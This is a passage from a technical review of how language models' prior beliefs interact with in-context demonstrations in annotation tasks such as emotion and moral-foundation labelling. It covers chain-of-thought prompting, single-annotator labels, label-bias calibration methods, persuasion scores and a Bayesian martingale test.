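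Paraphrases need checking for changes in meaning before use. Thomas and Thomas found that 7 of the 15 rewordings they audited in one category had changed the theorem's meaning, and a model that changes its answer to one of those is responding correctly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) had two judges screen 285 rewritten prompts and excluded any that either judge rejected. With the remaining 262, it found no reliable change in the behaviour it studied in any of four models.

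The scoring method has to stay the same across prompts and accept equivalent answers, or a change in phrasing will count as a change of belief. The last row of the table is a check against the opposite mistake, taking unchanged answers as evidence of a stable prior. If the instruction changes from labeling the writer's emotion to labeling the reader's, some answers should change, and a model whose answers never do may be ignoring the instruction.

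## Whether worked reasoning, single annotators or the answer itself weaken the pull

Correct demonstrations barely changed the larger models' answers about emotion. A strong prior is only one possible explanation. A bare label doesn't explain why the annotators chose it, and labels that combine several people's votes may contradict one another. The 25 messages may also contain nothing relevant to the query. The pull study's researchers tested these possibilities by adding written reasoning to the demonstrations, taking all the labels from one annotator, and putting the query itself in the prompt with its answer.

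### Demonstrations with written reasoning

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, usually after demonstrations that do the same. For *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, two experts independently wrote the reasoning for the demonstrations, and the main runs used one expert's version. The six models were small and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, all now several generations old. Each model labelled 100 comments from GoEmotions and 100 from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, whose annotators marked which of six moral concerns a comment expressed (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority or purity).

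Reasoning greatly improved the smallest model's scores on the emotion comments but barely improved those of the best models. It did not improve scores on the moral comments, though Chochlakis and colleagues later described the models' performance on that corpus as close to random.

The researchers tested whether the models used the reasoning at all by separately breaking its link to the message and its link to the label. Here x is a message, y its labels and r the reasoning. The example for the complaint about the cancelled train is invented.

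| Prompt | Sampled from | Reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | p(x, y, r) | "The writer is annoyed, and 'Naturally' is sarcastic" | anger |
| Random labels | p(x, r)p(y) | "The writer is annoyed, and 'Naturally' is sarcastic" | joy |
| Random reasoning | p(x, y)p(r) | "The writer is relieved about an exam" | anger |
| Both random | p(x)p(y)p(r) | "The writer is relieved about an exam" | sadness |

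Random reasoning changed the less capable models' answers considerably. In the more capable models, such as Llama 3 and the GPT models, answers from ordinary prompts were notably closer to answers from fully random prompts than to the dataset's labels. They were also closer to answers from prompts with random labels and no reasoning than to the dataset's labels. The researchers concluded that these models have "reasoning priors", meaning habits of explanation that the demonstrations don't change.

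Random labels on their own made little difference to the less capable models, but that is weak evidence of a prior. Reasoning that explains why the writer is annoyed reveals the emotion, whatever label follows it.

The experiment also measured how much the answers changed when the researchers swapped in the second expert's equally valid reasoning, a baseline that the original pull measure lacked. Random reasoning changed the smaller models' answers more than this swap did, so those models were using the reasoning. For the larger models, the main argument still depends on the comparison with the dataset's labels, which favours any model with repeatable answers.

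The two experts also judged whether the models' reasoning was relevant and plausible for the message, and then whether the label followed from that reasoning.

| Model | Demonstrations | Dataset | Reasonable reasoning | Label follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | Moral foundations | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | GoEmotions | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | Ordinary | Moral foundations | 92% | 91% |
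| Llama 3 70B | Ordinary | GoEmotions | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both random | Moral foundations | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | Both random | GoEmotions | 89% | 94% |

GPT-4o mini kept producing sensible explanations after about fifteen nonsensical ones, which suggests that the explanations came from its training. The 48% on the moral comments is an exception, because demonstrations whose labels had nothing to do with the reasoning led to answers with the same fault, so the model had picked up something from the prompt. The ratings also don't measure whether the reasoning was right. According to the experts, the models routinely missed sarcasm and then explained their misreading coherently.

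Newer tests give little reason to think that reasoning solves the problem. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), also about emotion, demonstrations usually produced better answers than zero-shot prompting, while chain-of-thought prompting usually produced worse ones. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a benchmark of Persian hate speech, tested models including GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 and found that reasoning gave no consistent advantage in identifying moral foundations. Casanova and colleagues tried to persuade models to correct their errors on toxic comments by adding demonstrations, then the dataset's definition, then a request to reconsider. By the third turn, the models had corrected only 18.7% of their original errors, and 8.5% of those made with high confidence.

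Reasoning did help when the question was about the annotators themselves. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate what share of people would apply a label. One test used 200 GoEmotions comments on which annotators disagreed about whether the comment expressed a positive emotion. Without demonstrations, the average error in the estimated share was 0.294 for chat models that answered directly and 0.237 for the same models with chain-of-thought prompting. It was 0.260 for DeepSeek-R1 and related models, trained to reason on problems with checkable answers.

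Ni and colleagues read a sample of responses to find out why the reasoning models did worse. In 85% of cases, these models focused on the annotation guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, whereas the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage this approach, and it could explain why built-in reasoning is more useful when a prompt states a prior in numbers. ModernBERT, a small classifier the researchers trained on thousands of human labels, had an error of just 0.148.

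### One annotator instead of a majority

Majority voting can produce inconsistent labels even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose half the annotators in a pool read any criticism of a politician as anger and the other half never do. If three people chosen at random label each comment, the majority label for a critical comment depends on which half supplied at least two of them. The label is in effect a coin toss, so neither half's rule can be learned from the combined labels.

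To test whether this explains the pull, Chochlakis and colleagues used the labels of five annotators from the moral corpus and six from GoEmotions. Within each group of two or three annotators, the prompts contained the same comments in the same order and differed only in their labels. The main tests used 45 demonstrations and the same six models.

Each annotator gets two scores. The prior score measures how well a model's answers match that person's labels when the demonstrations have random labels, and the posterior score measures the same match when the demonstrations have that person's own labels. The majority labels (the aggregate) get both scores too, as if they came from one more annotator. The paper lists the aggregate's rank for each model, and the averages over the six models are as follows.

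| | Moral foundations (rank out of 6) | GoEmotions (rank out of 7) | Percentile in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior score | 4.7 | 4.0 | 33rd |
| Posterior score | 5.3 | 4.7 | 22nd |
| Relative improvement | 4.0 | 3.8 | 39th |
| Middle rank, for comparison | 3.5 | 4.0 | 42nd |

(The percentiles count the share of all entries ranked below the aggregate, including the aggregate itself in the total, so a middling rank comes out at about 42 rather than 50.)

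The models therefore matched the majority labels worse than they matched most individual annotators, especially on the moral comments, which supports the idea that voting introduces noise. The improvement on the majority labels was about average. Chochlakis and colleagues consider this disappointing because the majority labels had a low prior score, and annotators with low prior scores tended to improve the most.

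That expectation is partly a statistical artefact. Relative improvement is calculated from the prior score, so an error in the prior score also distorts the improvement. Suppose a model's true prior score is 0.20 for each of two annotators, but with only 100 test comments, the measured scores are 0.16 for the first and 0.24 for the second. If the model then scores 0.24 for both when given each annotator's own labels in the prompt, its score seems to have improved by 50% for the first annotator and not at all for the second.

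Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the general formula. If s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the scores before and after, and r is the correlation between them, then

correlation(change, score before) = (r·s₁ − s₀) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2r·s₀·s₁)

If starting and final scores have equal standard deviations, the correlation between starting score and change is −0.32 when the two scores correlate at 0.8, −0.50 when they correlate at 0.5, and −0.71 when they are uncorrelated. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that expressing the change as a percentage doesn't remove the effect. In the annotator study, all the significant correlations between prior score and relative improvement were negative, but demonstrations that helped everyone equally could have produced them too. Clifton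 and Clifton recommend comparing final scores after adjusting for the starting score. Here that would mean checking whether the aggregate ends up below individual annotators who started at the same level.

Chochlakis and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that the models favoured minority annotators, whose labels agreed least with the majority. They correlated each annotator's similarity to the aggregate with the posterior score and with relative improvement. Of the 24 correlations, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and only one was significantly positive. But these figures come from 11 people, the significance tests treat three runs for the same person as separate data points, and there is no correction for the number of tests. The link with the prior score is weaker still, with seven negative correlations and four positive. Eleven coin tosses would give at least seven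 heads 27% of the time. When the demonstrations included reasoning, the correlations were split between positive and negative.

Trained classifiers showed the opposite pattern in a test on far more data. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, none of them prompted language models, on 46 datasets. Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others, while the number of labels an annotator had contributed made no significant difference. Both results can be true because a classifier learns mainly from the other annotators in the dataset, which makes an unusual person hard to predict, while a language model's prior comes from outside the dataset and may match a minority view.

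The best evidence that models can learn one person's habits comes from annotator 01 in the moral corpus. Unlike the other annotators, this person tended to choose "authority" whenever a comment mentioned an authority figure, a habit that should be especially easy to learn from demonstrations. With annotator 01's labels in the prompt, F1 for "authority" rose in 11 of 12 settings (six models, each with and without reasoning). For GPT-4o mini without reasoning, it rose from 0.228 to 0.399.

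The score for the comparison label, "equality", rose in nine of the 12 settings, although the researchers had noticed no clear habit for that label. The average gain was 0.11 for "authority" and 0.05 for "equality". Consistency seems to help, but the difference is smaller than one would expect if the model had simply learned the rule. Annotator 01 also used "authority" more often than the others, which the researchers acknowledge may have made it easier to learn.

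Chochlakis and colleagues compared how well the models matched the aggregate labels with how well they matched those of their best-matched annotator. Five of the six models did much better on the individual's labels on two of the three measures. Choosing the best annotator after seeing the results guarantees some advantage, so this is an upper limit on what switching to individual annotators could achieve. Trained classifiers still did much better than the models, and the researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to other factors, such as the complexity of the task.

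Other work supports using individual labels but doesn't settle how much of the pull they remove. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model can predict particular annotators' labels effectively from demonstrations in its prompt. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), adding components for individual annotators to a trained classifier improved its F1 on moral foundations by an average of 10.2%.

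### The answer in the prompt

A third possibility is that ordinary demonstrations are not relevant enough to the query. *Humans Hallucinate Too* controls for this with a test called Label-in-a-Haystack, which includes the query, with a label, among the demonstrations and then asks about it again. The instruction describes the usual task, such as recognising emotions, and doesn't mention copying.

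The models usually copied the label when it was the dataset's own. With 25 demonstrations on the emotion tweets, GPT-4o mini reproduced each emotion with an F1 between 0.867 (trust) and 1.000 (surprise), far above what such models score when they have to work out the labels themselves. A single demonstration that labels the message being classified can therefore change an answer that dozens of other demonstrations do not.

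The control used random labels. On the tweets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B copied these much less often, and their answers were closer to the dataset's labels, which were not in the prompt, than to the random labels, which were. Smaller models copied both kinds more readily. Llama 2 7B, for example, readily repeated even absurd labels. The position of the labelled query in the prompt made almost no difference, even when it came directly before the query's second appearance, so distance does not explain why the stronger models often didn't copy its label.

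A prior can lead a model to copy some labels from the prompt but not others, because a label the model considers less likely needs stronger evidence. Suppose a model puts 60% on joy, 30% on optimism and 1% on fear, and seeing a label beside the query multiplies that label's odds by 20. If the label is "optimism", its odds against joy rise from 1 to 2 to 10 to 1, and the model copies it. If the label is "fear", its odds against joy rise only from 1 to 60 to 1 to 3, and the model still answers "joy".

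The effect was weaker on Reddit comments. For GoEmotions, results for real and random labels differed clearly in only a few settings. On the moral corpus, models sometimes copied random labels more successfully than real ones, possibly because the random sets always contained at least one label, while many comments had no real labels.

Copying also depends on how a company trains a model to treat users. GPT-4 rejected implausible labels more selectively than the later GPT-4o mini, and the researchers suspect that newer models go along with the user even when their own prediction differs. When a model copies every label, the test can't distinguish a weak prior from a tendency to follow the user, which limits the test as a measure of the prior's strength.

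### Did the models reject the right labels?

Six student researchers, who did not see the model's verdict, judged whether the dataset's labels were reasonable. When a model had failed to copy a label, they also chose between that label and the model's alternative.

| Model and data | Copied labels judged reasonable | Rejected labels judged reasonable | Model's alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
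| GPT-4, tweets | 25 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 41 of 56 |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 42 of 60 | 12 of 39 | 31 of 39 |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 38 of 60 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 38 |
| GPT-4o mini, GoEmotions | 28 of 37 | 6 of 23 | 25 of 26 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini were good at finding bad labels, but the differences for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B were not significant. The judges did not prefer the models' ordinary few-shot answers to the dataset's labels. GPT-4's answers won 28 of 60 comparisons and GPT-3.5's won 33. A model's first guess is therefore no better than the annotators' choice, but its answer is worth considering when it differs from a label the prompt just supplied.

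The researchers then trained Demux, the small emotion classifier from the pull study, on the corrected labels. The scores are micro F1.

| Labels | GoEmotions | SemEval tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Corrected in training and test data | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| Corrected in training data only | 0.642 | 0.680 |
| Rejected examples removed from training | 0.652 | 0.679 |
| Model's ordinary few-shot answers | 0.427 | 0.613 |

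The paper describes the corrected labels as giving slightly better generalisation, but the improvement is tiny and appears only when the same language model has also corrected the test labels. With the original test labels, correction lowered the score by about 0.01. This doesn't prove that the corrections were bad, because the original test labels presumably contain the same kinds of errors as the training data. A fair test would need carefully checked labels produced by neither the model nor the original annotators.

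### Error or minority reading

The researchers call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. An annotator who labels "Another Sunday on my own" as "joy" has probably made a mistake, and it is useful if a model doesn't repeat it. But when a model doesn't reproduce a label, that shows only that the label is far from the model's prior, which is true of both mistakes and unusual but defensible readings.

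Sarcasm is a likely source of mistakes. If a model reads "Train cancelled again. Naturally." as calm acceptance, it may wrongly reject the label "anger" and supply a plausible replacement. It may also wrongly reject Annotator 01's "authority" labels, because each one looks like an error on its own and the consistent rule behind them is visible only when they are read together.

The models copied different annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even for two annotators whose labels had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.433. They rejected majority-vote labels more often than individual annotators' labels, which fits the finding that voting creates inconsistent labels.

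The most direct test used sentences containing slurs that some LGBTQ people have reclaimed. Each sentence had two harm labels, one assuming the writer belonged to the group and one assuming the writer did not. The prompts never mentioned which view the labels reflected, but the more capable models inferred it from the demonstrations and improved with more of them. They were still noticeably worse at accepting the labels that assumed an in-group writer. A label the model rejects here is often the view of the people the word refers to, so replacing such labels automatically would remove that view from the data.

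Human approval doesn't rule out this kind of loss. All six judges were men aged 20 to 28, and a reading they found unreasonable might make sense to other people. Even they found 12 of the 39 tweet labels that GPT-4o mini rejected reasonable, so about three in ten automatic replacements would have overwritten an acceptable label.

The researchers suggest showing a disputed message to its annotator again rather than always accepting the model's alternative. On a second look, the annotator will usually correct a slip but should keep a label that reflects a considered reading. Filling the rest of the prompt with that annotator's other labels would also help, because a habit like annotator 01's could then count as evidence for the disputed label.

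## Reading the prior from output probabilities

The emotion studies compared final answers, so they missed any change too small to alter a model's choice. A model's probabilities can reveal those changes. However, a probability of 60% for "joy" reflects both how the model interprets the message and how much it favours the word "joy" regardless of the message. The second influence is called label bias, and researchers usually try to estimate and remove it first.

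### The empty-input correction

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive review, then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they divide each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty input:

ratio(y) = p(y | input) / p(y | empty input)

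Rescaling the ratios to sum to one gives corrected probabilities. Here is an invented case.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Corrected | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The answer changes to "negative" because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review at all. (Zhao and colleagues put the ratios through a softmax function instead of dividing by their sum. This picks the same label but distorts the probabilities. For a model with no label bias, it turns 0.90 and 0.10 into 0.83 and 0.17.)

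With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for answering "positive", here from 0.5 to 0.7. It shifts every input's log-odds by the same amount, so the reviews stay in the same order from least to most positive. The empty input therefore shows the model's preference among labels, and the model's beliefs about a particular input show in how far the probabilities move from that baseline.

Zhao and colleagues traced the bias to GPT-3 over-predicting labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the smallest GPT-3 model classified nearly 90% of test reviews as negative. On a dataset with equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

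The correction sometimes helped a great deal. With no demonstrations, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. The gain depended on the choice of empty input. On film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man."

The method assumes that a model with no information should favour no label, which isn't always right. In the emotion tweets, joy is more than seven times as common as surprise. A model that expects this has a correct belief about the dataset, and the correction would remove that belief along with the bias.

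### Bias from the subject matter

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a bias that using "N/A" as the input does not reveal. They gave GPT-J random words in place of a tweet and asked whether the text was hateful. The model had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when the words were random English words, but it put 95% on "hate" when they were drawn at random from a dataset in which about half the tweets were hateful.

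They call this domain-label bias and measure it as half the total difference between the two sets of label probabilities, which is about 0.45 here. Their correction replaces "N/A" with 20 strings of random words from the dataset, each as long as an average input, and averages the results. It improved macro F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J across 24 datasets and 18% for GPT-3 on a subset of them.

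Larger models and more demonstrations did not remove the bias. On three tweet datasets where the bias was strong, GPT-3 scored 51.5 with no demonstrations and 48.0 with 16. Correction raised these scores to 61.4 and 63.1. Replacing the label names with X and Y removed the bias on the hate-speech data, but the original names worked best after correction.

Whether this should count as label bias is debatable. A model that answers "hate" to a jumble of words from these tweets is responding to the input, and its answer reflects a belief about what such words usually mean. That belief is part of the task prior, even if it is wrong for this dataset. Anyone who wants accurate labels should correct for it. The correction removes part of the prior, though, so anyone measuring the prior should record the belief first.

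### Measuring the bias directly

Both of these studies judged their corrections mainly by accuracy, which can improve while much of the bias remains. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured the bias itself in ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, on 279 tasks. Their first measure looks at probabilities. If p̄(y) is the average probability of label y over real inputs, with each true class weighted equally, and K is the number of labels, then

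BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/K|

The second measure, the relative standard deviation (RSD), looks at how evenly the model's accuracy is spread over the classes:

RSD = √((1/K) Σ (accuracy on class i − overall accuracy)²) / overall accuracy

Two invented models on a balanced yes/no task show how differently the measures can behave.

| | Probability of "yes" when the truth is yes | Probability of "yes" when the truth is no | BiasScore | RSD |
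|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model A always answers "yes", but its BiasScore is small because its probabilities favor "yes" only slightly. Model B gets every answer right despite a larger bias in its probabilities, but that bias might cause errors on harder inputs.

With two demonstrations or none, every model had an RSD of at least 0.6, so on most tasks the models did well on some classes and badly on others. Eight demonstrations lowered it to about 0.4, and adding more made little difference. Instruction tuning also improved RSD but often made BiasScore worse.

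The "N/A" correction increased the tuned models' bias, and the random-word correction mostly failed when the prompt had eight or more demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz suspected that tuned models rarely see such odd inputs in training, so they used the demonstrations instead. Their method removes one demonstration from the prompt, asks the model to label it, and repeats this for each of the others. The average of the resulting probabilities, with each label weighted equally, replaces the empty-input probabilities. Removing the demonstration prevents the model from copying its label. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method reduced bias more than either earlier correction, though RSD remained considerable.

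Label bias is still a problem in more recent work. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied models that judge whether answers are acceptable. These models tend to be lenient. Demonstrations skewed towards acceptance made the judge accept far more answers, while an equal skew towards rejection left its verdicts close to the human consensus. The second skew presumably offset the leniency, so a researcher who tested only that skew could have concluded that the model had no label bias.

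*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the corrections on diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. According to the paper, the usual corrections all adjust the log-odds between labels. It presents one of them as a way to find where the bias arises rather than as a practical remedy.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

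Label-bias methods estimate a model's starting preferences. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how far a piece of text moves the model's answers. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the context:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

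Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a context changes them to 0.3 and 0.7. The score is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) = −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A score of zero means the context changed nothing. The susceptibility of a question is its average persuasion score over many contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

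This average equals the mutual information between context and answer, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The two are equal only if the baseline p(a | q) is the model's answer probabilities averaged over all the contexts, which is how Du and colleagues formally define it. Using the zero-shot probabilities as the baseline can give a different result. If every context moved the model's probabilities for two answers from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the average divergence from the zero-shot probabilities would be 1.03 nats, but the mutual information would be zero, because knowing which context the model saw would not help predict its answer.

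For demonstrations, divergence from the zero-shot answer measures how far they shift a model's predictions, while mutual information measures how much those predictions depend on which demonstrations the model is given.

### Familiar and invented names

Du and colleagues expected answers about familiar people and places to be less susceptible to context. They tested six Pythia models, which have public training text and 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 relations from the YAGO database of facts. For each relation, such as a country's official language, they took 50 real names and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They also wrote 600 one-sentence contexts, some neutral ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), some emphatic and some negated. They used both open questions and closed (yes-or-no) questions.

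In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open and 61 when they were closed. The smallest model showed no such difference, and the gap generally grew with model size. Names that often appeared near the right answer in the training text tended to be less susceptible, but the correlation was weak (Spearman's ρ = −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking).

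These results support the idea that more exposure in training produces a prior that is harder to move. But each name appeared in only six of the 600 contexts. Contexts that mentioned the name were more persuasive for nearly all relations, but the other 99% dominated the average. The scores may therefore reflect how easily irrelevant text distracts a model more than how it handles contrary evidence.

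In a follow-up, *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters. When they sampled contexts as before, real names were only slightly less susceptible than invented ones. The difference disappeared when they used a new method, up to 70 times faster, that estimates susceptibility from how much tiny changes in the numerical representation of a question would alter the answer. The method treats all directions of change as equally likely, an assumption with no theoretical basis, so it may have missed the effect.

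Larger models were no less susceptible than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning increases susceptibility, but their evidence is weak. For Llama 3 8B, average susceptibility rose only from 0.37 to 0.39 nats. For Llama 2 7B, they report a rise from 0.34 to 0.57, but the tuned model averaged 0.23 on closed questions and 0.61 on open ones. The study used equal numbers of each, so the model's overall average should be about 0.42.

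All these experiments test facts the model learned in training. A model that resists a false statement about a country's capital may still adapt easily to an unfamiliar use of the word "surprise".

### The direction of the change

The persuasion score measures how much the probabilities changed, but not whether they moved towards the right answer. A change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.37 nats, as does a change to 0.1 and 0.9. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses a symmetric version, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of probabilities with their average and has the same limitation.

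Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add a target, such as the label that an expert chose:

targeted score = distance(answers without context, target) − distance(answers with context, target)

The simplest score is the increase in the target's probability. In the example above, a change from 0.1 to 0.7 scores +0.6 if the second answer is the target. For ratings, the distance also depends on how far the probability has to move along the scale, so moving probability from a rating of 1 to a rating of 4 is progress towards a target of 5.

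The score can reveal effects that don't appear in the model's final answers. When a prompt contained nine positive film reviews and one negative one, the negative review influenced the targeted score more at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. The ratings the model gave did not show this pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues also used the score on a labelling task. Qwen2.5 7B placed sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point left-right scale, and the target was the average expert rating. The prompt contained either detailed definitions or five expert-labelled examples.

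| Added to the prompt | Social issues (785 sentences) | Economic issues (3,623 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +0.011 | +0.016 |
| Five demonstrations | +0.062 | −0.072 |

On average, neither addition moved the model far, and the demonstrations moved it away from the experts on economic issues. Individual answers changed much more, in both directions. With the demonstrations, the variance on social issues was 0.175 (a standard deviation of about 0.42). The researchers used a single random set of five examples, so a different set might have moved the average the other way.

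Like pull, this measure shows whether correct examples bring a model closer to the human labels. Its advantage is that repeatable answers don't raise the score, because it doesn't compare one set of the model's answers with another. But a score near zero can mean either that the model barely responded or that its responses cancelled out, so the spread needs reporting too.

### Zero-shot probability and reliance on demonstrations

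In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) examined the internals of models to see whether a strong prior makes them rely less on demonstrations. Kim tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters on tasks such as matching countries to capitals or letters to arbitrary numbers. The paper distinguishes the task schema (the general kind of task) from binding (the link between a particular input and its answer).

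To measure reliance on the schema, Kim copied the output of a late layer from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If that output encodes the kind of task, copying it from a prompt about food should make foods more probable in a prompt about sports. The reliance score is the effect of copying from the same kind of task minus the effect of copying from a different kind, as a percentage of the demonstrations' normal effect. Kim measured the prior as the zero-shot probability of the correct answer's first token.

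Among 28 pairs of task and model, those with a higher zero-shot probability tended to have a lower reliance score (Spearman's ρ = −0.596, with a 95% interval from −0.794 to −0.277). The score averaged 112.0% for the half of the pairs with the weakest priors and 68.6% for the other half.

We can learn little from this about resistance to contrary evidence, because a high zero-shot probability for the correct answer means that the prior and the demonstrations agree. A model that already gives "Paris" a high probability depends less on examples to show that the task is to name capitals. The threshold between weak and strong priors was also very low, at a probability of 0.1%. Some probabilities may be low only because the query alone didn't make the task clear. The 28 pairs are also not independent observations, because they reuse the same tasks on several models.

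Kim's analysis of failures addresses conflict more directly, but it covers only 11 binding failures among 24 test samples, all from one model, OPT-1.3B. It attributes none of these failures to the prior answer and 72.7% to "recency bias".

| Wrong answer | Failures |
|---|---|
| Matched the model's top zero-shot answer | 0 |
| Matched the answer in another demonstration | 8 |
| Other | 3 |

With 11 cases, the 95% interval for the share of copied answers runs from about 39% to 94%. Even with a count of zero, the true rate of prior answers could be as high as about 24%. The name "recency bias" is also misleading, because the definition includes a match with any other demonstration, however early it appears in the prompt.

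The paper gives contradictory results for the effect of the prior in these samples. One passage reports a success rate of 83.3% for items with strong priors and 41.7% for those with weak priors, but a later passage reverses the figures. In a separate test with 200 trials, Kim tried to transfer a pairing, such as Tim with basketball, from one prompt to another. The transfer failed more often when the answer it had to replace already had a high probability. So the prior may affect whether a model follows new evidence, even if the model's errors don't match its zero-shot answer.

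Zhao and colleagues give better evidence of copying. On a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model repeated one of the four answers 50.2% of the time, although repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16, which is real recency bias.

A model's failure to follow demonstrations therefore doesn't prove that its prior pulled the prediction. Suppose the right label for a message is "optimism", the model's zero-shot answer is "joy", and one demonstration has the label "anger". If the model answers "joy", the error is consistent with pull from the prior, but if it answers "anger", copying is more likely. In a flipped-label test with two labels, pull and copying are hard to tell apart because the wrong answer matches both the prior and the label on many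 of the demonstrations. A test with more labels could leave the zero-shot answer out of the demonstrations, so a model that still gave that answer could not have copied it from them.

### Where probabilities are missing or misleading

Many closed models don't reveal their probabilities. *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting response bias, works only on models that do. The paper suggests estimating the bias in closed models by sampling many answers at a high temperature, which may be less precise. A high temperature also changes the quantity being estimated. At a temperature of 2, for instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

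Small samples are a particular problem for persuasion scores. An answer with a 10% probability has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 samples. If the answer is missing from the zero-shot samples but appears after the model sees the context, the estimated score is infinite.

Answers with several tokens are a problem even in open models. Du and colleagues used only the next token's probabilities, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token, such as "New York" and "New Delhi". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for also relying on the first token, such as scoring "Abbreviation" by "Ab" alone, and proposes one that uses the whole label.

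Anyone scoring whole labels has to decide whether to adjust for length. Suppose one label is a single token with a probability of 0.40, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.70. The second label's full probability is 0.35, so the first label ranks first. Many studies, including Reif and Schwartz's, adjust for length by averaging the log-probabilities of a label's tokens. Converted back from logs, the second label's average is √0.35, or about 0.59, so it now ranks first. This adjusted figure is not the probability that the model would write the label. Neither method counts the probability of other wordings of the same answer.

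When several labels, such as emotions, can apply at once, the probabilities of single labels don't describe the whole answer. A researcher could ask the model a yes-or-no question about each label, but this changes the task and may bias the model towards "yes".

Later training can also change a model's confidence without changing the balance between its prior and the evidence. Gao and Gao found that instruction tuning made the influence of both word meaning and demonstrations about 2.5 times as large. If tuning multiplied all the log-odds in the earlier example by 2.5, the starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would become 0.996 and 0.004, and the later ones would become 0.11 and 0.89. The persuasion score would rise from 1.03 to 4.57 nats, even though the context would be no stronger relative to the prior. Someone comparing the raw persuasion scores of a base model and its tuned version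 could therefore mistake greater confidence for greater openness to evidence. Gao and Gao's ratio of word meaning to demonstrations avoids this problem because the multiplier cancels out.

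## Testing whether a model's beliefs behave like a Bayesian prior

Every measure so far assumes that a model has one set of beliefs about a task and revises it as demonstrations arrive. This assumption can be tested without knowing what the beliefs are, because predictions made from any prior using Bayes' rule must be consistent with each other in certain ways.

### The martingale test

Suppose a reasoner's belief about a biased coin is Beta(7, 3), so its probability of heads on the next toss is 70%. Heads would raise this to 8/11, or 72.7%, and tails would lower it to 7/11, or 63.6%. Before the toss, the expected new prediction is

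0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

which is the same as the present one. A reasoner that expected its prediction to rise should have raised it already. Now take a model that also starts at 70% but would move to 80% after heads and 60% after tails. Its expected new prediction is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 74%. By imagining tosses, it becomes more confident of heads without learning anything about the coin.

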